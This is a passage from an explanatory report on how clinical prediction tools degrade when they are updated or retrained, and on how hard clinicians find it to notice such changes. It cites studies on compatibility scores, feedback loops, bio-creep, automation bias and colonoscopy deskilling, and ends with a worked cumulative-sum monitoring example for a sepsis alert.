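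Ordinary training does not take the previous version into account. Bansal and colleagues tested how this affects compatibility by training one model on 200 examples and a second on 5,000 for each of three tasks. One task was to predict which patients would die in hospital. With logistic regression, a simple statistical model, the area under the curve (AUC) for this task rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but compatibility was only 0.40. With a small neural network, the AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.84, and compatibility was 0.76.

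The figure of 0.40 is surprisingly low. If the first model had classified 80% of patients correctly, the second could have been right about at most 52% of all patients, which does not look like an improvement. The thresholds may explain this, because AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients, while compatibility also depends on the cutoff each version uses to separate yes from no.

The researchers' remedy is to change what the training tries to minimise. Training normally reduces a *loss*, a number that grows as the model's predictions get further from the truth. They add a penalty for new errors:

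new loss = ordinary loss + λ × (ordinary loss on the cases that version 1 got right)

The developer chooses λ, which sets how much extra weight training gives to patients whom version 1 classified correctly. At λ = 0, training is the same as usual. At λ = 1, these patients count twice as much as those version 1 got wrong, so the new model is more likely to keep classifying them correctly.

Raising λ at first improved compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but increasing compatibility further could noticeably reduce accuracy. The researchers also tried training the new model to copy the old one's predicted probabilities, but this worked less well because the old model was less accurate and its probabilities were unreliable.

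### Compatibility for risk scores

The compatibility score above needs a yes-or-no answer, but many clinical scores have no fixed threshold. Emergency staff may use a score to decide whom to see first, and two surgeons may operate at different levels of risk. In *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility*, Ötles, Denton and Wiens (2023) give an example in which both versions rank every patient perfectly, yet compatibility can be 0.5, 0.75 or 1 depending on where the new threshold lies.

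They therefore compare pairs of patients. Each pair consists of one patient who had the outcome, such as death, and one who did not. A version ranks the pair correctly if it gives the first patient the higher risk. *Rank-based compatibility* is then:

Cᴿ = (pairs that both versions rank correctly) ÷ (pairs that version 1 ranks correctly)

Cᴿ is closely related to AUC, the share of all such pairs that a single version ranks correctly. In a small example with 11 patients and 30 pairs, version 1 ranks 26 pairs correctly and version 2 ranks 28 correctly. Version 2 corrects three of version 1's four errors but reverses one pair that version 1 ranked correctly, so Cᴿ is 25 ÷ 26, or 0.96.

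If the new version ranks patients at least as well as the old one, Cᴿ, the share of the old version's correctly ranked patient pairs that the new version also ranks correctly, cannot fall below (AUC₁ + AUC₂ − 1) ÷ AUC₁. For AUCs of 0.80 and 0.84, that minimum is 0.80, so the new version could misrank up to a fifth of the pairs the old one ranked correctly. The minimum rises as the AUCs rise, but a hospital still cannot tell from a better AUC how many familiar judgements will change.

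Ötles and colleagues tested a training penalty they had developed on MIMIC-III, a research database of intensive-care records. Their models used data from the first 48 hours of a patient's stay to predict death in hospital. They used 1,000 patients for the original model, 5,000 for the update and 2,577 for the final test. For comparison, they trained 150 candidate updates without the penalty and selected the one with the best combined score for AUC and compatibility. They repeated the whole process 40 times.

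With accuracy and compatibility weighted equally, Cᴿ was 0.966 with the penalty and 0.947 without it, a difference of 0.019 (95% confidence interval 0.005 to 0.035). The penalty cut the share of previously correct pairs that the update reversed from 5.3% to 3.4%, or by about a third. It also lowered AUC by 0.009, with an interval from a loss of 0.030 to a gain of 0.011. The researchers describe this as no significant loss, though a loss of a few hundredths remains possible. Of the 121 combinations of settings they tried, 57 significantly improved compatibility without significantly lowering AUC.

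The researchers do not yet know what counts as a good value of Cᴿ, and they did not test whether clinicians work better with a more compatible model. They suggest using the threshold-based score for tools like sepsis alerts, where users expect the same kinds of patient to trigger them, and Cᴿ for tools that help users rank patients.

### Retraining on records that the tool has changed

Both compatibility scores assume that the recorded outcomes are right. But once a tool is in use, its alerts change what happens to patients, and the vendor may train the next version on those patients' records. As the first section explained, early treatment of a correctly flagged patient can make the warning signs look harmless in those records.

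Replacing a score that already guides treatment can cause trouble for the same reason. *Model Updating After Interventions Paradoxically Introduces Bias* analyses how the old score's effect on treatment leaves the new one miscalibrated. In an invented example, 40 of 100 patients with similar results would develop sepsis without early treatment. The old score rates them as high risk, so staff treat them early and only 20 develop sepsis. A new model trained on these records gives such patients a 20% risk. If staff consider that too low to act on, 40 of the next 100 will develop sepsis.

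A tool's wrong prediction can also come true because clinicians act on it. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, consider a model that wrongly predicts that a patient will die. If the doctors believe it and give palliative care instead of treatment, the patient may die, and the record will make the prediction look correct. A model retrained on such records will predict death more often.

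The researchers simulated this with 31,269 intensive-care records from MIMIC-IV, a successor to the database above. About 10% of the patients had died. The first model wrongly predicted death for 20% of the survivors, which was its false positive rate. New records then arrived in batches. When the current model wrongly predicted death, the simulation changed that patient's outcome to death with a probability that represented how far clinicians trusted the model. The researchers updated the model on these altered records and reset its threshold each time, aiming for the original false positive rate.

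With full trust, the false positive rate in a separate group of patients, whose records the simulation left unaltered, kept rising over 50 updates. AUC stayed about the same, so a team that looked only at AUC would not have noticed the problem. The model still ranked patients in roughly the right order, so a suitable threshold existed, but nobody could find it from the altered records.

The retraining method made a large difference. False positives rose fastest when each update used only the newest batch, and slowest when the training data still included the original records from before deployment. Retraining from scratch on only the past year's data was one of the worst options, although earlier research had recommended it for coping with a change of record system. A team that discards old data to correct for drift may therefore make this feedback worse.

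Full trust is an extreme assumption, even allowing for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. The effect was much smaller when the simulated clinicians were sceptical. Adam and colleagues also reduced it by leaving out records whose outcomes the model might have altered. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022), by the same researchers, warns that updates can amplify a model's errors unless developers take steps to prevent it. Because of this risk, *MLHOps* (2023), a review of how to run machine learning in healthcare, advises developers to consider the model's complexity and the choice of threshold.

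### When one model spoils the data for another

Vaid and colleagues (2023) simulated the case in which following a model's predictions saves patients. They used 130,000 intensive-care admissions from Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, according to Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*. The models predicted death or acute kidney injury within five days of admission. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) gives the results for three situations:

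| What the hospital does | Result in the simulation |
|---|---|
| Uses a model that predicts death, then retrains it once | The model loses 9% to 39% of its specificity |
| Uses a kidney model, then builds a model that predicts death | The new model loses 8% to 15% of its specificity |
| Uses both models at the same time | Each lowers the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

If these losses are proportional, a 9% fall would lower the sepsis alert's specificity from 90% to about 82% and raise its false alerts from 950 to about 1,720 a year. A 39% fall would raise them to almost 4,300 a year.

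A hospital could most easily overlook the second situation. Preventing kidney injury also prevents some deaths, so the kidney model changes the records that another team will use to build a model that predicts death. That team may not know the kidney model exists. Vaid and colleagues recommend that hospitals track which patients a model's predictions have affected, and that developers simulate their plan for updating a model at each site before using the model there.

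### What happened after 100 real alerts

The size of these effects depends on how often an alert changes what happens to a patient, which had to be assumed in the simulations. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*. They studied CHARTwatch, a model that has predicted deterioration on the medical wards of St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto since 2020, because the hospital had to decide whether to retrain the model.

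The team followed 100 consecutive alerts by surveying clinicians and reviewing patients' charts. Clinicians agreed with 30 alerts, disagreed with 34 and had already expected the other 36. The team then simulated retraining with a 10%, 30% or 50% chance that a patient would survive because of an alert. The 10% simulation came closest to what the team had observed.

One estimate for CHARTwatch is that retraining on altered outcomes would change AUC by less than 2% each time, but that the losses would add up. This is much milder than the worst simulations suggest, and it comes from a tool in real use. However, the estimate covers one tool at one hospital and was presented as a conference-style poster. Doctors who expected or disagreed with most of the alerts may also have had little reason to change their plans, so a tool that staff follow more closely could do more damage to its own training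 data.

Colacci and colleagues found that it may help to remove patients who had an alert but no bad outcome before retraining, since the alert may have saved them. But with the sepsis alert, this filter would remove all 950 false alerts a year along with the patients whom early treatment had protected. Every flagged patient left in the data would have sepsis, so the new model might overestimate the risk of similar patients. The filter would also be wrong for the problem Adam and colleagues described in 2020, where the suspect records belong to patients who had an alert and did die. A vendor has to know how staff respond to alerts before deciding which records to leave out.

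### Bio-creep

A series of updates can also do harm even if each one seems acceptable. Drug researchers call this *bio-creep*. If each new drug is shown to be at most slightly worse than the last, later drugs can still be much worse than the first. As the previous section described, this could lower a sepsis alert's sensitivity from 80% to 65% in five updates.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the problem for medical software. They point out that software is at greater risk than drugs because companies can change it quickly and easily. A company could cause harm unintentionally, for example by seeking a cheaper model that uses fewer inputs or by fitting a model too closely to its training data.

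In the simulations, a company repeatedly proposes new versions and a fixed rule decides which to accept. A version passes if the data show that, compared with an earlier version, at least one of sensitivity and specificity is better and neither is more than five percentage points worse. The rules differ in which earlier version they use.

In one simulation of 200 rounds, each proposed version is 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other. The measure that gets worse alternates, so two consecutive updates lower both measures by 1.25 points. In another simulation, the proposed versions improve for 15 rounds, then switch between getting worse and getting better every ten rounds. The table gives the sensitivity of the version in use at the end, averaged over 50 runs.

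| Rule | Versions slowly get worse | Versions improve, then fluctuate |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the original | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the original | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with the latest accepted version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with every accepted version | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing each version with the latest one allowed bio-creep, a gradual decline in performance over successive updates. Specificity fell from 78.7% to 71.9%. If the sepsis alert lost seven percentage points in both sensitivity and specificity, it would catch 35 fewer septic patients and produce 665 more false alerts a year.

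Comparison with the original prevented this, but once the program had improved, the original was so easy to match that the rule also accepted much worse versions. The comparison the FDA wants, with the unmodified device, also does not necessarily protect later gains. Suppose updates had raised the sepsis alert's sensitivity from 80% to 88%, and the next one lowered it to 81%. The new version would still beat the original, but it would miss 35 more cases a year than the version staff had grown used to.

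Feng and colleagues propose the rule in the last row, which requires a new version to pass a test against every version accepted before it. The rule also limits the expected number of bad approvals, since a company that runs enough tests will eventually pass one by chance. In the simulations, the limit was 0.2 in any 15 rounds. A variant lets the company earn a larger allowance by proving that a version is clearly better.

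The stricter rule delays good updates. In a simulation where every proposed version was four points better than the current one on both measures, average sensitivity over 20 rounds was 75.3% under this rule. It was 77.1% when each update was compared only with the latest version, and 79.0% when every update was accepted without a test.

These results mostly assume that patients and data stay the same, which is unlikely in a hospital that needs updates because they have changed. When Feng and colleagues made the versions' relative performance rise and fall over time, their rule accepted versions that were worse on average but happened to look better during the test. Final sensitivity was 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for the original program. The difference was smaller when averaged over the whole run (68.7% compared with 71.2%), but the hospital would still have done better without updates.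 A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), therefore studies rules for populations that change.

Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) also argue that clinical models need updating when their training data go out of date, but that updates may introduce new risks. They propose a framework for monitoring them. Feng and colleagues doubt that a fully automatic rule can both prevent bad updates indefinitely and accept good ones quickly. They suggest that an automatic rule could handle routine updates, while experts carry out a full review every couple of years.

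## Can clinicians notice at the bedside that a tool has changed?

An update can do harm until staff learn where the new version fails. To learn this, a doctor has to recognise individual errors, such as a missing alert for a patient with sepsis, and also notice when errors become more common. The second is much harder because it takes many patients, not just one, to estimate how often the alert is wrong.

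### Twenty septic patients a year

Suppose a doctor looks after 20 of the 500 septic patients a year at the hospital with the invented alert. At 80% sensitivity, the alert misses an average of four of her patients a year. If sensitivity falls to 70%, it misses an average of six.

The actual number of misses varies from year to year. If misses are independent, the number follows a binomial distribution. If the doctor becomes suspicious at six misses, she will be suspicious in about 20% of years even when the alert has not changed, and she will overlook a real fall in 42% of years. Waiting for eight misses would cause fewer false alarms, but she would then overlook the fall in most years.

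| The doctor becomes suspicious at | Chance in a year with no change | Chance in a year after the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Six or more misses | 20% | 58% |
| Eight or more misses | 3% | 23% |

To keep false suspicions to 5% and notice a real fall in the alert's sensitivity 80% of the time, the clinician would need to see about 120 septic patients, which would take her six years. The hospital treats that many in three months. Over a full year, the alert would miss 150 of the hospital's septic patients instead of 100. The standard deviation of the yearly total is only about nine, so an unchanged alert would have less than a one in a million chance of missing 150.

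Complaints from several doctors do not prove that the tool has changed either. If 25 doctors each treat 20 of the septic patients in a year, about five of them will have six or more misses even when nothing has changed. After the fall, about 15 will. Five worried doctors may therefore just have had bad luck, and a manager can only find out by adding up the misses of all 25.

### Misses that nobody connects with the alert

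This calculation is generous to the doctor because it assumes she knows about every miss. When an alert fails to fire, nothing appears on her screen. She may recognise and treat the infection herself without thinking about the alert, or another team may diagnose it after the patient moves to intensive care. If she learned of only half the misses, she would expect to know of two a year before the fall and three a year after it. She would learn of four or more in 13% of years before the fall and 35% of years after it.

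The alerts that do fire do little to reveal a fall in sensitivity. Her share of the hospital's alerts is 54 a year, 16 correct and 38 false. After sensitivity falls to 70%, she gets 52. If the hospital had instead lowered the threshold, as in the first section, she would get 94, of which 76 are false. She would probably notice within a few months that alerts had gone from one a week to almost two. Staff are therefore likely to complain about the lower threshold, even though it finds more septic patients, and to overlook the fall in sensitivity.

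Something like this seems to have happened with a real sepsis alert, the Epic Sepsis Model, from a large supplier of electronic records. Hundreds of US hospitals used it before anyone evaluated it independently, according to Sánchez (2026) in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning. When researchers checked 38,455 hospital stays in one health system, the model had a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%. Sánchez points out that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so they cannot judge calibration across a population.

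Small numbers cannot be the whole explanation, though. At a sensitivity of 33%, a doctor who sees 20 septic patients a year would have about 13 who set off no alert, which is enough to notice without statistics. Probably few doctors connected these patients with a missing alert. The model may also have performed this badly from the start, so staff had no better period to compare it with.

### When the advice for one patient is wrong

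Experiments suggest that doctors find it difficult to recognise even a single wrong output. This should be easier than noticing that a tool has changed, since the doctor has the patient or the scan in front of her.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, a standard grade for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting a category for each mammogram. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

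| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms for which the system's suggestion was wrong. The set-up also resembles using a tool that gets worse after an update, because the readers came to trust the system on the first ten images, before it started to make mistakes.

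The size of the effect is somewhat uncertain. As Sánchez notes, the system was simulated and was wrong far more often than products in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the answers. The comparison is also between right and wrong advice. Right advice probably raised some of the scores in the middle column, so wrong advice may do less harm, compared with no advice, than the table suggests.

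*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) is a smaller experiment that does include readings without AI. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) on 20 brain scans, with and without AI. On the scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without AI and only 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 of 30 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 of 30 for very experienced readers. The study had too few readers to show that experts are immune to the AI's errors, and Dratsch and colleagues' results suggest that they are not.

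Both experiments mainly concern wrong advice. A sepsis alert that has lost sensitivity fails by not firing, and one of the studies in Sánchez's review tested this kind of failure. Ten breast-screening readers from the UK's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had not marked, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong. The previous section assumed that staff would find half of the septic patients whom the alert missed. If something similar happened on a ward, they might find fewer because they were waiting for an alert.

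This tendency does not seem to be specific to machines. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice and attributed it either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice impaired their diagnoses to a similar extent whichever source was named. People may find it hard to set aside advice from a source they think is competent.

Language models might make this worse, because their wrong answers read as fluently as their right ones. In interviews for *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* (2026), 17 of 22 participants worried about AI errors delivered with confidence. A consultant surgeon said he can usually detect a junior doctor's mistake from signs such as a gap in the history or an uncertain voice. An AI may give a wrong answer without any such sign, and a junior doctor may not feel able to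 question it. These are opinions, and Sánchez found no study that directly tested whether fluent language increases automation bias.

Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which physicians diagnosed less accurately when a language model's suggestions contained deliberate errors in three of six cases, even though all 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI.

Doctors also seem to have trouble recognising when a language model is right. In another trial, 50 physicians worked through complex written cases, and those with access to GPT-4 scored a median of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Nobody measured why the physicians gained so little, but they may have asked it poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. A more general explanation, suggested by Sánchez, is that a doctor can check a mark on a scan by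 looking at that spot, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. If this is right, staff will find it harder to notice errors in a tool that drafts or diagnoses than in one that marks images.

### Explanations of a biased model

One response is to have the program explain its output, so that a doctor can see when it has relied on the wrong thing. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with written cases. The researchers randomly assigned clinicians at hospitals in 13 US states to see the AI's predictions with or without an explanation showing which parts of an image had influenced the prediction. They had deliberately biased some of the models.

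Seeing a standard model's predictions with explanations raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over their baseline. Predictions from a biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and Jabbour and colleagues found that explanations did not reverse this loss. This is surprising because some explanations revealed the bias by highlighting irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

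Explanations may not add much even when the model is sound. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% when they saw its prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the image had influenced it. The last increase was not significant.

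One reason may be that most such explanations are approximations, which a separate method calculates after the model makes its prediction. Sánchez warns that small changes to the input can alter them, and that a persuasive explanation may increase trust without helping anyone tell correct predictions from wrong ones. Hospitals should therefore not expect an explanation panel to reveal that an update has gone wrong, though a clinician who studies the panel closely might occasionally notice the problem.

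### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

A doctor can recognise that a tool has missed something only if she could have found it herself, so if using the tool weakens that skill, she also becomes less able to check the tool.

The best-known evidence for this comes from Poland. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four centres that in late 2021 began using a program to mark possible polyps during colonoscopy. The program then switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the program was introduced with those done in the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after its introduction, to give doctors time to get used to it.

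The measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. It fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and their average experience was 27.6 years.

The later patients included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, but were also slightly younger, which works the other way. Adjusting for age and sex hardly changed the result. Other objections are harder to answer:

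- The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those with AI, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. In Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the heavier workload could have lowered detection by itself.
- The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so nobody can check whether they were rushing.
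- The largest fall was at the centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%. An unusually high rate tends to come down again by chance, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this regression to the mean may have contributed.
- Three months is a short time for a doctor with decades of experience to lose a skill. Osmani thinks the doctors may just have changed their habits.

The detection rate on days with AI was 25.3%, higher than on days without AI but no higher than before the program arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials may overstate the benefit of AI because using it makes doctors worse on days without it. But the figures could look much the same if workload or a different mix of patients had lowered detection on all days.

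The fall was uneven. Five of the 19 doctors were women, and their rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. On these figures, the five women accounted for about two thirds of the shortfall. The rates of advanced adenomas and cancers did not fall, but both were too rare in the study to support firm conclusions.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described the study as hypothesis-generating in their reply to letters about it. In one of those letters, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) distinguish automation bias from "skill reallocation", where doctors practise a task less because a tool reliably does it. They do not consider reallocation harmful in itself, but consider it unsafe if the hospital fails to preserve the skills staff need when the tool is absent, degraded or misleading.

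A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss. It followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

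| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results differed significantly between the first and last phases. The inexperienced doctors did better with AI, but that gain did not clearly last. Most of the apparent improvement in the 36.3% figure disappeared when the researchers accounted for differences between individual doctors.

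This result could still be consistent with the Polish one. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade after AI is removed. The experienced Norwegian doctors also showed no measurable benefit from the AI, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose skill.

The Norwegian study has weaknesses too. Three of the inexperienced doctors did only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in the last phase. For this group, that phase began on average well over a year after the first, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill. The same problem affects a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, discussed by Pedersen and colleagues, which found no decline in detection without AI after AI was introduced. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*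 (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who learned with AI later did better on quality measures than those who learned without it, but the study followed only six doctors.

The Polish design is more relevant to a hospital whose tool might change without warning, because it tested doctors who still used the AI regularly. But those doctors could see that the AI was off. A doctor who doesn't know that the tool has become less sensitive would still expect it to mark the polyps, and might search less carefully than the Polish doctors did.

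A single doctor may also see too few cases to notice a change. The Polish doctors averaged about 42 colonoscopies each without AI before the change and 34 after it. Budzyń and colleagues say that this was too few to assess individual doctors reliably, even with every result on record. A doctor relying on memory would have had even less information.

### What staff can notice before the statistics do

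Clinicians can spot some faults from a single output because it is obviously wrong. Suppose the hospital laboratory switches from reporting lactate, a substance that often rises in the blood in sepsis, in millimoles per litre to milligrams per decilitre. The numbers become nine times as large, and the sepsis program reads them as if nothing had changed. A nurse who gets an alert for a patient who is dressed and waiting for a taxi home will suspect a fault the same day, whereas a monthly report might take weeks to show it. Sánchez's review similarly distinguishes explicit contradictions, which clinicians can recognise at the bedside, from a gradual loss of calibration, which they cannot.

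Staff can also notice a fault that affects one group of patients. Suppose 10 of the hospital's 500 septic patients each year are on dialysis. The old version of the alert flagged eight of them, and the new one flags none. The hospital's total misses rise from 100 to 108 a year. An unchanged alert would miss 108 or more in about one year in five, so the total gives no reason for concern.

The doctor in charge of the dialysis unit, however, sees no alert for any of her first five septic patients after the update. The chance of the old version missing all five was 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If she knows that the alert should have fired, she has good reason to report the problem after five patients, while the hospital's figures could look normal for years. Small samples are much less of a problem when the fault is severe and one person sees all the affected patients.

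A problem is harder to notice when the affected patients are spread among many doctors. Sánchez describes an audit by Obermeyer and colleagues of an algorithm that selected patients for extra care, using past spending as a measure of illness. Because less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, the algorithm selected too few Black patients. In a simulation, using a direct measure of illness raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. A doctor could not have seen this from one patient's score, and the researchers needed the records of 49,618 patients to find it.

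Staff also often know more than the data team about how a tool fits into the working day. An alert that arrives an hour after the doctor has started antibiotics may count as correct when the hospital calculates sensitivity, but the nurse knows it was useless. In the study of CHARTwatch in Toronto, researchers learned by asking clinicians that they had already expected 36 of 100 alerts. Pedersen and colleagues advised their doctors to switch on the AI only while withdrawing the colonoscope, but two reported keeping it on for the whole examination. A polyp detection rate would not have shown that. The staff of a lung clinic know when they have skipped the breathing test that determines which of Fibresolve's models assesses a patient.

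It is unclear how often such reports have exposed a fault in a clinical algorithm after it changed. Hospitals may have little reason to publish these episodes, so staff could be more useful than the published record suggests. In the two failures Sánchez describes, those of the Epic Sepsis Model and the spending-based algorithm, researchers measured the problem using tens of thousands of records.

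## How can a hospital measure whether a tool still works?

A hospital can detect changes that no single doctor would notice, because it can combine results from all its patients. It has to store the tool's output, find out later what happened to the patients, compare the two at regular intervals, and decide in advance how large a difference requires action.

A review cited in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment. Most health organisations rely on manual audits and periodic reviews, according to *AI Monitoring*, a post from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement that draws on the experience of a group of healthcare leaders.

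### What to record

For every prediction, the hospital should log the input values, the output, the time, the alert threshold and the version number. It should store the input values as the program received them, because staff may later correct an entry or add a late result. The hospital can use the version number to check whether a rise in missed cases began just after an update. If the tool uses a foundation model, the log should also identify that model and the prompt, as far as the vendor discloses them.

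The hospital also needs a definition of the outcome that stays the same from month to month. For the invented sepsis alert, someone must decide which patients count as having had sepsis and when it began. If the definition relies on diagnosis codes and the coding staff change how they assign them, the alert may appear to get better or worse even though neither the program nor the patients have changed.

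### Shifts in inputs, outcomes and the relation between them

The first section described shifts in the inputs, P(X), in the frequency of the outcome, P(Y), and in the relation between them, P(Y | X). These shifts show up in different data and at different times.

| What the hospital plots | When it has the data | What a change may mean | What the plot cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as age or lactate | Same day | Different patients, new equipment or a broken data feed | Whether predictions are worse |
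| Scores and number of alerts | Same day | Any of these, or a new version | Whether predictions are worse |
| Share of patients with sepsis | After diagnosis | An outbreak, better prevention or new coding habits | Whether the program still separates septic patients from others |
| Sepsis rate among patients with similar scores | After diagnosis | A given score no longer means the same risk | Why the meaning changed |

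Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022) point out in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* that a fall in performance does not by itself identify the kind of shift. In the invented hospital, the positive predictive value fell from 30% to 17% when sepsis cases halved, although the program worked as before. Measuring performance separately in patients with and without sepsis helps to narrow down the cause. If sensitivity and specificity hold steady while the predictive value falls, sepsis has probably become rarer. If sensitivity falls, either septic patients now present differently, or the program or its data feed has changed.

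A hospital that only plots a tool's inputs can miss a serious problem. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of a model trained to predict deaths from COVID-19 before there was a vaccine. After vaccination became common, the model would greatly overestimate the risk. The scans might look much the same as before, so to detect the error, the hospital would need to know which patients had died.

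Some teams also plot how much weight the program gives to each input. Feng, Phillips and colleagues warn against over-interpreting these plots. If lactate seems to have become more important, for example, patients may just have more extreme lactate values. The plot does not show whether lactate still predicts the outcome.

### Choosing a measure

IHI describes a model for predicting readmission in heart failure that had an acceptable area under the curve (AUC). But the hospital's oversight committee found that most of the model's high-risk flags were wrong. The AUC had not shown this because it measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk. IHI recommends also tracking whether clinicians use the tool and whether patients benefit. For the sepsis alert, a hospital could record how often staff respond and how long patients wait for antibiotics.

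The hospital also has to decide what it wants to test. Dolin and colleagues separate a test for any shift in the data from a test for worse performance. For the second, the hospital chooses the largest loss it will tolerate, τ, and looks for evidence that

M₀ − M₁ > τ

where M₀ is performance before deployment and M₁ is performance now. Alternatively, it can set a minimum that M₁ must meet regardless of past performance.

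The conclusion depends on whether the hospital is testing for any loss of sensitivity or for a loss larger than it tolerates. Suppose the sepsis alert used to have a sensitivity of 80% and flags 90 of 125 septic patients (72%) in one quarter. If sensitivity were still 80%, a result this low would occur only about 2% of the time, so sensitivity has probably fallen. But if the hospital tolerates a loss of five percentage points, it has to test against a sensitivity of 75%, at which a result this low would occur about 25% of the time. The hospital therefore cannot yet say that the loss exceeds its limit.

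### A cumulative-sum chart for missed sepsis

A hospital that relies on quarterly figures will be slow to detect a fault that begins in the first week of the quarter. A *control chart* plots a measure as data arrive, with limits that show when its variation is unlikely to be due to chance. Factories have long used these charts, and Feng, Phillips and colleagues suggest that hospitals adapt them to clinical algorithms.

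The simplest kind, the Shewhart chart, judges each result separately. It works well for a sudden, large fault but is slow to pick up a small, lasting one. The *cumulative-sum chart*, or CUSUM, adds up the excess from week to week:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − expected − k)

Here x(t) is the number of missed cases in week t, and S starts at zero. The allowance k stops small excesses from accumulating, and is usually half the increase the hospital wants to detect. The maximum keeps S from falling below zero, so a run of good weeks cannot hide a later fault. The chart raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit, h.

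The invented alert misses 100 septic patients a year, or about two a week. The hospital wants to detect a rise to three a week, so it sets k = 0.5, and it chooses h = 4. Each week it therefore subtracts 2.5 from the number of missed cases and adds the result to a running total. A fault begins in week 5.

| Week | Missed cases | Missed cases − 2.5 | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −1.5 | 0 |
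| 3 | 3 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 5 (fault begins) | 3 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 4 | +1.5 | 2.0 |
| 7 | 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 4 | +1.5 | 3.0 |
| 9 | 3 | +0.5 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 4 | +1.5 | 5.0 (alarm) |

The alarm comes in week 10, the sixth week of the fault. In those six weeks the alert has missed 20 septic patients, eight more than expected. No single week would have looked suspicious, because an unchanged alert would miss four or more patients about one week in seven.

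A lower limit would give an earlier alarm but also more false alarms. With h = 2, the alarm would have come in week 8. The table below gives averages for the same chart, assuming that missed cases follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events.

| Limit h | Average time between false alarms | Average delay if misses rise to three a week |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 weeks | 4 weeks |
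| 4 | 47 weeks | 8 weeks |
| 6 | 2.5 years | 11 weeks |

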